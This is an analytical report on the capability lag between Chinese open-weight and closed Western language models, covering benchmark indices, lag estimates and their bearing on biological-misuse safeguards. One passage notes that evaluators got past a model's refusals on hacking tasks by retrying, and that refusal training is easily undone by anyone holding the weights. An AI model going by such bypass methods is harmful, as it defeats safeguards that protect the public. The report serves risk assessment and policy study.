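# How far Chinese open-weight language models trail closed Western models, and whether the delay buys time on biological risk

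## Open-weight and closed models, and why a delay matters for biological risk

A large language model is a computer program that answers a prompt by running it through an enormous set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, likens them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm turns as the program works through vast amounts of text, until it predicts text well. The weights hold much of what the model has learned. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model.

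The developer of a closed model keeps the file of model weights on its own servers and lets people use the model through an app or an API, which other software can send requests to. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file online for anyone to download, run and change. The most capable American models are closed, while many of the most capable Chinese models are open-weight and trail the American ones by some months.

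Those months matter for biological risk. Governments and developers worry that a capable enough model could help a person with little training produce or spread a dangerous pathogen, for instance by working out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. The developer of a closed model can withhold that help, but nobody can withhold it once a model of the same ability is available to download. The restriction on the closed model therefore protects people only until then.

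### What a developer gives up by publishing

Publishing weights has advantages, which *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a special task, and pay only for the computing. No company can change or withdraw the model its users rely on. Some safety research also needs the weights, including part of AISI's own.

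A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control over how the model is used. Requests to a closed model pass through the developer's machines, so the developer can monitor them for signs of misuse, ban users, and run a filter (usually a second model, called a classifier) that blocks dangerous questions or answers. If the model turns out to be more hazardous than the developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Someone running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model sends the developer nothing, so the developer can't do any of these things.

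Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a downloaded copy will also decline them at first. But AISI describes this training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights, since the same methods that taught the model to refuse can teach it to comply. Sometimes retraining isn't even necessary. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past the refusals by repeating the attempt a few times.

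A developer can also try to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start. Moonshot AI did this with hacking material before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model was still far better at breaking into software than its predecessor. Moonshot's figures don't show whether the same method would work better for biology.

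Outsiders also have trouble checking what a developer removed, because open-weight models are usually not open source. Lambert (2026), in the Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models*, uses "open source" to mean that the training data and code are published along with the weights. Few developers publish all three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the standard definition of open source.

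Publishing a model's weights is permanent because the weights are a file, and people copy files. A developer can delete its own upload, but the copies on other people's disks still work, and their owners can share them and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. If someone discovers a flaw in a closed model's safeguards, the developer can fix it for every user at once. With an open-weight model, the developer can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch, and the people of most concern have every reason to keep the old one.

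Licences do little to change this. Lambert sorts them into permissive ones, such as the MIT licence that DeepSeek uses, and custom ones with conditions. The conditions are mostly commercial. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Some other licences forbid harmful uses, but courts have not yet tested most of these terms, and breaching a contract is unlikely to deter someone planning a biological attack.

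Hardware is a more serious limit. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the file is about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. A user therefore has to rent a group of specialised servers or find a company that hosts the model. A host may add its own filters, but a user who dislikes them can switch to another host. The hardware limit also weakens over time as smaller models improve. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier (the best performance of any publicly available model at a given date) within a year or less.

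### The developers and their current models

Three Western companies make the leading closed models. In early December 2026, their strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a composite index, which combines results on many tests into one score. Fable 5.2 had the top score on that index, 368, on 3 December. The companies may also have better models that they have not released.

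Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the leading open-weight model on that index, with a score of 337. Moonshot launched it as a service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. For the twelve days in between, it was in effect a closed model, and Moonshot could still have withdrawn it.

DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention to Chinese open-weight models in early 2025. The company now offers another open-weight model, V4.1-Flash. It updated this model on 17 October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026).

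The other two Chinese developers are less straightforward. Alibaba, the e-commerce group that makes the Qwen models, released its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November without publishing its weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. The contrast is somewhat overstated, because Qwen3.8-Max, from August 2026, was the first model in the Max line whose weights Alibaba published, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (PyTorchKR, 2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Alibaba has promised to publish smaller Qwen4 models. It also said that it had given Qwen4-Max safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

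Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched its GLM-5.4 model in November without publishing the weights. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes the company's plan to release them "after completing necessary safety hardening". Until then, the best GLM model that anyone can download is GLM-5.3, from August.

### Open against closed is not China against the West

In the first years of open-weight language models, most of the important ones were Western, not Chinese. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, did much to popularise them when it released Llama in 2023. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* calls Llama 2 70B, also from 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models has seven entries from February 2023 to July 2024: four from Meta, two from the French company Mistral, and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

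The shift to Chinese models came around the end of 2024. On the same timeline, ten of the eleven entries from DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to GLM-5.3 in August 2026 are Chinese. The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss, from August 2025. The timeline is one researcher's selection of key models, not a ranking, but only a very different selection would hide a change of that size.

American companies still release open-weight models, too. Google publishes the Gemma models and Nvidia the Nemotron models, and Meta has released Muse Spark Open. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Ergo scored 323 on the index that Raschka used, the highest of any American open-weight model and about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

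For biological risk, the important difference is between open-weight and closed models. A dangerous open-weight model from Amazon would be as easy to download as one from Moonshot, and neither company could recall it. Qwen4-Max is Chinese but closed, so Alibaba can monitor its users and cut off their access. Nationality matters because it affects who has authority over the decision to release weights. The US government could in principle forbid American companies to release them, but it has no such power over a company in Beijing.

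Neither the US nor the Chinese government has so far used its powers to stop publication. The US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes an order from the US Department of Homeland Security that restricts DeepSeek's company and models in federal civilian procurement. The order doesn't restrict downloads. China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring developers to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert read the draft as giving open-source technology automatic approval and think the alarm about it is overblown, but they acknowledge that the Chinese government could later use the same framework to tighten control.

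### Four kinds of access restriction

Western companies and governments have four main ways to limit who can use a hazardous capability.

When a developer offers a model as a public service, it trains the model to decline dangerous requests and runs classifiers that catch what the training misses. These safeguards apply to everyone who uses the service, so a biologist with a legitimate question about a virus may get the same refusal as someone who means harm.

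**Programmes for vetted users.** To reduce that problem, a developer can check who users are and what they work on, then lift some of the filters for those it approves. Staff at a vaccine laboratory might get help that the public does not. Such programmes also let defenders work with a capability before it becomes generally available.

**Regional blocks.** A developer can refuse to serve whole countries, or companies controlled by owners in those countries. One purpose is to stop rival developers from collecting a model's answers in bulk and training their own models on them, a technique called distillation. Customers can try to get around a block by using a reseller or a connection in another country.

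**Limits on chips.** Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, and US export controls have restricted Chinese laboratories' access to them since 2022. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that the laboratories "talk about it all the time". Enforcement is a weak point. In July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

Refusals, filters and vetting restrict the use of a closed model, but they work only until an equivalent open-weight model is released. After that, a person blocked from the closed model can download the open-weight one. Regional blocks and chip limits are meant to slow the developers who would release that equivalent. This would lengthen the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it, and so keep the closed model's safeguards useful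 for longer.

Chip export controls may also work against their own purpose by encouraging Chinese developers to publish their models' weights. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand overwhelmed its computers within three days and it stopped taking new subscribers. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on hardware Moonshot did not have. Chan thinks a shortage of computing power makes publishing more attractive, though he does not think the export controls fully explain why Chinese developers do it. If he is right, the controls slow Chinese models down and also make them more likely to be open.

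### The question

A model crosses a danger threshold in biology when it could materially help someone cause serious harm. This help is called uplift, meaning how much better the person does with the model than with their other resources, such as a search engine. Suppose a closed model crosses the threshold, and its developer notices and restricts access. How long is it before a model that anyone can download crosses the same threshold?

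That interval is the preparation window. AISI applies the same idea to hacking, where defenders with access to the best closed models have some time to act before similar abilities become available without the safeguards. The window opens when the closed model crosses the threshold, even if no one has noticed, so slow testing uses up part of it. It may open before the model's public release if the developer tests the model privately and acts on what it finds. It closes when the weights of an equivalent model are published. If a Chinese developer launches a model only as a paid service, the window stays open, but the launch is a sign that it may close soon.

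A general ranking of models isn't enough to determine the length of this window, because the lag varies by skill. Epoch AI puts it at about four months on its general index and six to seven months on hacking, and AISI warns that its own hacking results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. A model could come close to the frontier in programming and still be well behind it in virology, or the other way round.

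## Composite benchmark indices: how they measure the lag and what they show since 2023

Most published estimates of the lag come from composite indices because a single benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions or tasks, is informative only for a limited time. Nearly every model fails a new benchmark. Within a few years, sometimes a few months, the best models get almost everything right, and their scores no longer show which is better. A model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may therefore have no informative test in common, but an index that combines many benchmarks, from easy to hard, can still place both on one scale.

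### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. If two students take different exams and one scores 60% and the other 80%, their scores alone don't show who is better, because one exam may have been harder. Other students' scores on each exam are evidence of its difficulty, but those scores also depend on the students' ability. Item response theory therefore estimates the difficulty of the exams and the ability of the students together.

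Epoch AI describes the same circularity for AI models. A model counts as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models score badly on it. Many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, so a computer can estimate ability and difficulty together by searching for the values that best fit all the recorded scores.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has one number, its ability, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope:

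expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the expected score changes around that point. Two of the benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well only if their ability is close to its difficulty, because nearly all others score close to 0% or 100%.

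The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A score of 140 is meaningful only relative to other scores, but a ten-point gap should represent the same difference in ability anywhere on the scale.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to work out the method in full. It used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method estimated the models' abilities without using their release dates or training compute. The estimates still rose steadily over time, which is some reassurance that the index measures something real.

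A single number can't describe everything a model does, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They chose one because it was the simplest thing to try. When they compared predicted with actual scores, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. *Frontier Lag*, an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, describes the benchmarks behind the ECI as falling into five groups: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (in which a model carries out many steps by itself), knowledge and writing. No group is devoted to biology or laboratory work, so two models with equal ECI scores could differ a good deal in virology.

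The ECI doesn't seem unusual as a measure of general ability, though. *Frontier Lag* (2026) repeated two of its main tests with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models, and both results were in the same direction as with the ECI.

### A gap in points and a lag in months

The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day. The capability lag is how long ago a closed model first reached the open-weight model's level. People often use the two interchangeably, but they can change in quite different ways.

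*How far behind is open-source AI?* (Bulatov, 2026) compares scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as of 17 June 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had 51 points and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had 60, a gap of nine points. GPT-5.4 had reached GLM-5.2's level 3.4 months earlier, and that interval is the lag. If Anthropic had not yet released Fable 5, which was about a week old, the score gap would have been smaller but the lag would have been the same.

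Points also mean different things on different indices, so gaps are easier to compare in months. Converting points to months requires knowing how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without such reasoning have improved by six points a year. A seven-point gap therefore equals six months at the faster rate and fourteen months at the slower one.

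The lag is the figure most directly relevant to the preparation window, because both are lengths of time. The score gap gives some indication of how much better the defenders' tools are during that window.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. On 3 December, Raschka put its lag at 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows by one day each day until such a model comes out, so a list of lags at release records only the lowest values.

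The measured lag also depends on the end date, because a developer can offer a model as a service before it publishes the weights. On 17 July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Kimi K3 as comparable to GPT-5.5, which was then 85 days old, but Moonshot had only announced plans to release the weights. Raschka counts to the day the weights became public and gets a lag of 95 days for Kimi K3. That is the right date for assessing misuse, because the preparation window stays open until the weights are public.

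### A worked example: Kimi K2.6

New models arrive every few weeks or months, and each one raises the frontier by a jump. An open-weight model's score almost always falls between those of two earlier closed models, so whoever measures the lag has to choose which one to count from. The scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 are a good example.

| Model | Type | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
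| GPT-5 Pro | closed | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open-weight | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

Raschka and Bulatov both look for the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight one. For Kimi K2.6 that is Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag is 153 days.

One can also count from the release of the last frontier model that Kimi K2.6 beat. That model is GPT-5 Pro, which came out between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag is 195 days. GPT-5 Pro counts as a frontier model under this rule only because it scored 0.21 points higher than GPT-5, and the uncertainty interval around its score runs from 146.92 to 157.69. If it had not scored higher, the count would start from GPT-5 and the lag would be 256 days, so 61 days of lag depend on a difference that the data can't really establish.

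scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that picking the nearest frontier model above or below will always under- or overestimate the time, and prefers to fit smooth lines through the scores and compare those. The crudest version of this is a straight line from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro. It passes Kimi K2.6's score in late September 2025, which gives 208 days.

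Small differences in an open-weight model's score can change the measured lag just as much. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94. The first closed model to score at least that high was GPT-5, so GLM-5.1 was 243 days behind. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5. The first closed model to match it would then have been GPT-5 Pro, and the lag would have been 182 days.

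However, the 256-day figure measures something that matters more for access restrictions, which is how long open-weight models took to match a particular closed model's score. If a government had worried about an ability that first appeared with GPT-5, it would have had 256 days before Kimi K2.6 became the first open-weight model in the table to score as high. For an ability that first appeared with GPT-5 Pro, it would have had 195 days. No open-weight model in the table had matched Gemini 3 Pro's score when Epoch AI's data ended on 28 May, 191 days after that model's release.

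All of these are longer than 153 days because the lag at release measures only the shortest wait. A strong open-weight release usually passes several levels of performance on the same day, and the lag is counted from when closed models reached the highest of them. Closed models reached the lower levels no later than that, so the lag for those levels is at least as long. If a danger threshold lies between the old open-weight record and the new model's score, the preparation window for it was at least as long as the lag at release, and probably longer. This assumes that the dangerous ability rises in step with the index, which may not hold for biology.

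### How Epoch AI reached four months

The best-documented recent average is Epoch AI's estimate from late May 2026. It calculates the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May instead of for every release, so it doesn't measure the lag only at its low points.

For each day, the researchers took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far. They then found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than this open-weight model. The lag is the number of days between the two dates. They averaged these lags over the whole period.

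An ECI score is an estimate from a limited set of benchmark results, and a somewhat different set would have produced a somewhat different score. To judge whether an older frontier model was "not significantly better" than an open-weight model, the researchers measured this variation with a standard technique called the bootstrap. Many times over, they drew a new collection of results at random from the real one, so that some results appeared several times and others not at all, and recalculated every model's score from it. If the open-weight model beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of these recalculations, they counted it as having caught up.

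They always compared two models within the same recalculation, because a random draw can push many models' scores up or down together, and comparing scores from different draws would add noise unrelated to which model is better. For the same reason, the published intervals can't settle the question. Those of Kimi K2.6 (148.44 to 159.28) and Gemini 3 Pro (150.79 to 161.36) overlap along most of their length, but one can't tell from the overlap how often Kimi scored higher.

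The average lag was four months. It rose to six months when the researchers instead required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher than the closed model's. The average score gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Going by the slope above, if one model gets 72% of ARC-AGI tasks right, a model 8 points behind it would get about a third right.

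The choice between four and six months matters because the 5% rule favours open-weight models: one that lost 94 out of 100 recalculations would still count as level. Models with few benchmark results pass more easily because their scores are less certain. The rest of the data suggests that six months is the better best guess for when open-weight models drew level, since a gap of eight points, at 14 points a year, is nearly seven months. Four months is closer to the earliest point at which one could no longer rule out that they had drawn level. A government planning for the worst might reasonably use the four-month figure, as long as it knows what that figure measures.

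Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the lag may be too short. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers put more effort into raising public scores. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Second, the index only includes models with enough public results, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

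Missing results can also make the lag look too long. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026, four days after Kimi K2.6, and had no ECI score in the May table. If it would have scored higher than Kimi K2.6, the true lag in the last month of the period was shorter than the calculated one. Epoch AI had acknowledged the same problem in October 2025, when it had too few results to score some new open-weight models.

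### From a year to three months

Estimates since 2024 appear to show the lag shrinking quickly. In November 2024, TIME reported on an Epoch AI study of hundreds of notable models released since 2018, which used individual benchmarks and training compute. The lead researcher, Ben Cottier, put the best open models about one year behind. The main example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months.

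Most of that drop must come from a change in method rather than a real narrowing of the gap. The October 2025 figure is an average over January 2023 to October 2025, and the 2024 study had already covered about the first 22 of those months. If open-weight models had been a year behind throughout 2023 and 2024, no plausible improvement in 2025 could have brought the average down to three months.

The October 2025 estimate used the ECI, which was then new. It measured how much later the best open-weight score reached each level of the index than the best closed score did. As in the later study, differences that weren't statistically significant counted as ties. The estimated lag was 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), and the score gap was 7 points (interval 0 to 14). Both intervals are wide, and the lag varied a great deal within the period. At one point it disappeared, when Llama 3.1 405B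 was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

### Why Llama 3.1 405B was both 16 months and 71 days behind

Llama 3.1 405B was 16 months behind according to Epoch AI's 2024 account, but had completely caught up according to its 2025 account. Raschka puts the same model's lag at 71 days, and the differences between these estimates aren't due to arithmetical errors.

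The 16 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to July 2024, when Meta published Llama 3.1 405B. This count measures the time from a closed model's release until an open-weight model matches it. Raschka starts with Llama and looks back for the first closed model that was as good. That was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024, 71 days before Llama. The counts differ because Llama, the first open-weight model to surpass GPT-4, surpassed it by enough to match GPT-4o as well.

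The two answers are so far apart because the frontier hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On the ECI scores of May 2026, GPT-4 had 125.96 points and GPT-4o had 128.91, a rise of about three points in fourteen months. SemiAnalysis attributes this to OpenAI building GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 while it worked on reasoning models. When the frontier is that flat, scoring three points higher shortens a model's measured lag by more than a year.

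A flat frontier also makes the lag very sensitive to revisions. Epoch AI calculates all the scores together, so new results for other models can change a model's score. In October 2025, Epoch AI scored Llama 3.1 405B at 128.05 and GPT-4o at 128.42. GPT-4o was the first closed model to score at least as high as Llama, which gives a lag of 71 days, the same as Raschka's count on another index. By May 2026, Llama's score was 129.05 and GPT-4o's was 128.91. The first closed model at or above Llama's score was now Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024, which cuts the lag to 33 days.

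The measured lag behind GPT-4 depends on whether ties count as matches. If they do, DeepSeek-V2 had already matched GPT-4 in May 2024, about 14 months after GPT-4's release, even though it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126.

For a policy that restricts access to a closed model, the relevant figure is 16 months, because it measures how long no one could download a model with GPT-4's level of ability. The 71-day figure badly understates that time, but it is a warning that once open-weight developers get past one level, they may be close behind on the next.

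### Release by release

The table below shows the lag at release, in months, for several models that led the open-weight field when they came out. The ECI column gives lags calculated with the look-back rule from May 2026 scores. The other two columns give Bulatov's and Raschka's figures, which are based on two different indices from Artificial Analysis.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | ECI | Intelligence Index | Progress Index |
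|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 1.1 | – | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 | 9.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1.1 | – | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | 3.3 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 7.5 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5.0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | – | 2.2 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | – | 3.4 | – |
| Kimi K3 | summer 2026 | – | – | 3.1 |
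| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | – | – | 2.1 |

Where two indices cover the same model, their results differ widely, most of all for DeepSeek V3. Bulatov rates it level with Claude 3 Opus and 9.8 months behind, the widest lag among the 23 record-setting open-weight models in the series. On the ECI, it scores six points above Claude 3 Opus, and the lag is 3.4 months.

The ECI is probably closer to the truth here. Bulatov applied the 2026 version of the Intelligence Index to every model, including old ones. Its benchmarks are hard for today's models, so models from 2023 and 2024 all score near the bottom, where their order is noisy. Bulatov acknowledges this, and removed one small model by hand because the index ranked it above plainly stronger models. The ECI includes older, easier benchmarks that can still separate models of that generation. Because Artificial Analysis changes the tests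 in its Intelligence Index from version to version, Raschka instead used the company's Progress Index, which keeps models from different years on a common scale.

Bulatov's page describes a lag that peaked at nearly ten months around DeepSeek V3 and has since narrowed to between two and three and a half months. Without the doubtful peak, the narrowing is much smaller. In the ECI column, the lag grew instead. It was one to three months in 2024 and early 2025, and five months or more between December 2025 and April 2026. *How far behind are open models?* also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

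On this evidence, the lag has moved up and down since mid-2024 without a clear direction. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025, from three months to four. But the earlier estimate was 3.5 months, with an interval reaching up to 5.3, and the two studies averaged differently, one over levels of the index and the other over days. The score gaps are also hard to compare. In October 2025, Epoch AI illustrated its seven-point gap with the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but on the May 2026 scores those two models are only 2.7 points apart.

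The newest figures, from Raschka, are among the shortest, with lags of 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December 2026, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and better, so Ergo didn't improve on the best model people could download. Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary, unofficial ECI score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, which suggests steady progress rather than a sudden leap.

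Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months. That comparison includes closed-weight Chinese models, so the lag for Chinese open-weight models alone must be at least as long. Much of the difference from the three-month average for all open-weight models probably comes from 2023 and 2024, before Chinese developers took the open-weight lead from Meta. The two comparisons now cover mostly the same developers.

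### A history in eras

SemiAnalysis argues that every benchmark belongs to a period, so it rejects a single continuous series and divides the history into three eras. It chose about four benchmarks that mattered in each era, set the era's best result to 100, and averaged the others relative to it.

In the early scaling era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 in mid-2023, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A year later, Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo with a score of 86, and in December 2024 DeepSeek V3 came within two points of GPT-4o. By then OpenAI had started the reasoning era with o1. DeepSeek-R1 began only 12.1 points behind o1, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1 came out. The agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks on a computer, is considered to have begun with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed that model after 4.8 months.

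SemiAnalysis concludes that with each era, open models take half as long to catch up with the era's first closed model. Three eras are not many to base a law on, and the result for the last one depends on which closed model is used as the starting point. SemiAnalysis chose Opus 4.5 because experts found it more reliable in use, although GPT-5.2 did better on SemiAnalysis's own benchmarks. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is shorter than the previous era's 8.5 months, but not half as long. On the ECI, Opus 4.5 wasn't at the frontier even when it was released, because Gemini 3 Pro had come out six days earlier with a higher score.

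Their account of how the gap moves is more persuasive than the halving. A closed developer finds a new method and jumps ahead, the others work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next jump. If that is right, an average over several years hides what matters most for a new danger, which is the size of the gap when the danger appears. A dangerous ability that came from a new method would appear when the closed developer's lead is largest, giving defenders much more time than one that grew gradually out of known methods.

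Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's agentic benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. This is partly because Anthropic has built better products around it, but largely, they say, because benchmarks are an imperfect stand-in for real tasks, and public ones are easy to train for. This result is a reason to be careful with all of these series.

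## Private benchmarks and US government evaluations

A developer can raise a model's score on a public benchmark without making the model much better at anything else. The questions are on the internet, so they can end up in the training data, and the model then partly memorizes the answers. A developer can also train the model on tasks built to resemble the benchmark until the score goes up, which researchers call hill-climbing. Both are harder with a private benchmark, whose makers keep the questions secret.

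Tuning models to benchmarks shortens the measured lag only if open-weight developers do more of it than closed ones. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese developers do slightly more, because they want to be seen as close behind the best closed models. But Lambert also thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to tuning alone. The leading American laboratories pay very high prices for training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring, and the laboratories following them buy these later at a steep discount. A model trained in an environment that resembles a benchmark scores better but also learns something, so tuning and real progress are hard to tell apart.

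Private tests can also make the lag look longer than it is. If a tester sends private questions to a Chinese developer's own service, the developer could keep them. Many testers therefore use another company that hosts the same open-weight model and promises to store nothing. Some of these hosts run the model with subtle errors that lower its scores. Closed models rarely have this problem, because testers use them through the companies that developed them.

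### Seventeen benchmarks, public and private

The most direct comparison of private and public benchmarks is *How far behind are open models?*, a study that Ihle (2026) presented on the forum LessWrong on 28 May. It covers eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching a level and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several levels on 12 September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 reached on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The study measured about 110 such lags.

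Recent delays were eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six months on public ones. The researchers used the same counting rule for both, so the rule can't explain the difference. When they repeated the analysis with only Chinese open-weight models, the results since July 2024 were about the same.

These waits tend to be longer than the lag at release because the study counts a wait for every level that an open-weight model passes, including the low ones. For this reason, one data point for Kimi K2.5 is about ten months, although the model was less than ten months behind the frontier overall. The study omits levels that no open-weight model has reached yet, and some of those waits may turn out to be the longest.

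The difference between private and public tests could come from what they test as well as from tuning. The public benchmarks are mostly school and competition mathematics, factual knowledge and coding. The private ones include visual puzzles, trick questions, research-level mathematics and long software tasks, and open-weight models may be worse at those. *How far behind are open models?* also sorts the benchmarks by type of skill, and the lag is longest for reasoning. But all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so the breakdown can't separate the two explanations.

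Faults in the data probably add to the difference. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and can see most of its problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, has to send its unpublished questions to closed developers' servers to test their models, but it tests open-weight models on other companies' machines. If either kind of exposure raised the closed models' scores, it made the lag look longer. On the public benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, all the open-weight crossings depend on scores that the developers reported themselves, which could make the lag look shorter.

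Chance also affects the results. The first model to reach a level has often had a lucky run, and closed models get more chances at one because testers usually run more of them than open-weight models. The researchers also had to decide which waits to count when a benchmark lacked results for some important models. They left most of these decisions to Claude Opus 4.7 and overruled some, each time to include a data point it had rejected.

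Most of these problems lengthen the private lag or shorten the public one, so eight to ten months is probably in the upper part of the plausible range. The researchers suspect that the gap on real work is even larger, though they call this speculation and the study has no data on it. Their reasons are that developers train mainly on tasks a computer can check, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks, and that the big closed laboratories have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers.

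### WeirdML, FrontierMath and assembling furniture

Single benchmarks are noisier than an average, but they make it easier to see what a model failed to do. WeirdML, which Ihle runs, tests whether a model can write machine-learning code for 19 unusual problems. The model gets five tries per run and keeps its best result. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of the results from the summer of 2025, found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4.

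DeepSeek-R1 was one to four months behind at release on the indices in the previous section, but on WeirdML it never caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models. An improved R1 from May 2025 also fell short, as did Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which only drew level with DeepSeek. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had matched that model's advance. In April 2026, Lambert still described open-weight models as very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but noted that they do unexpectedly well on countless other obscure tests.

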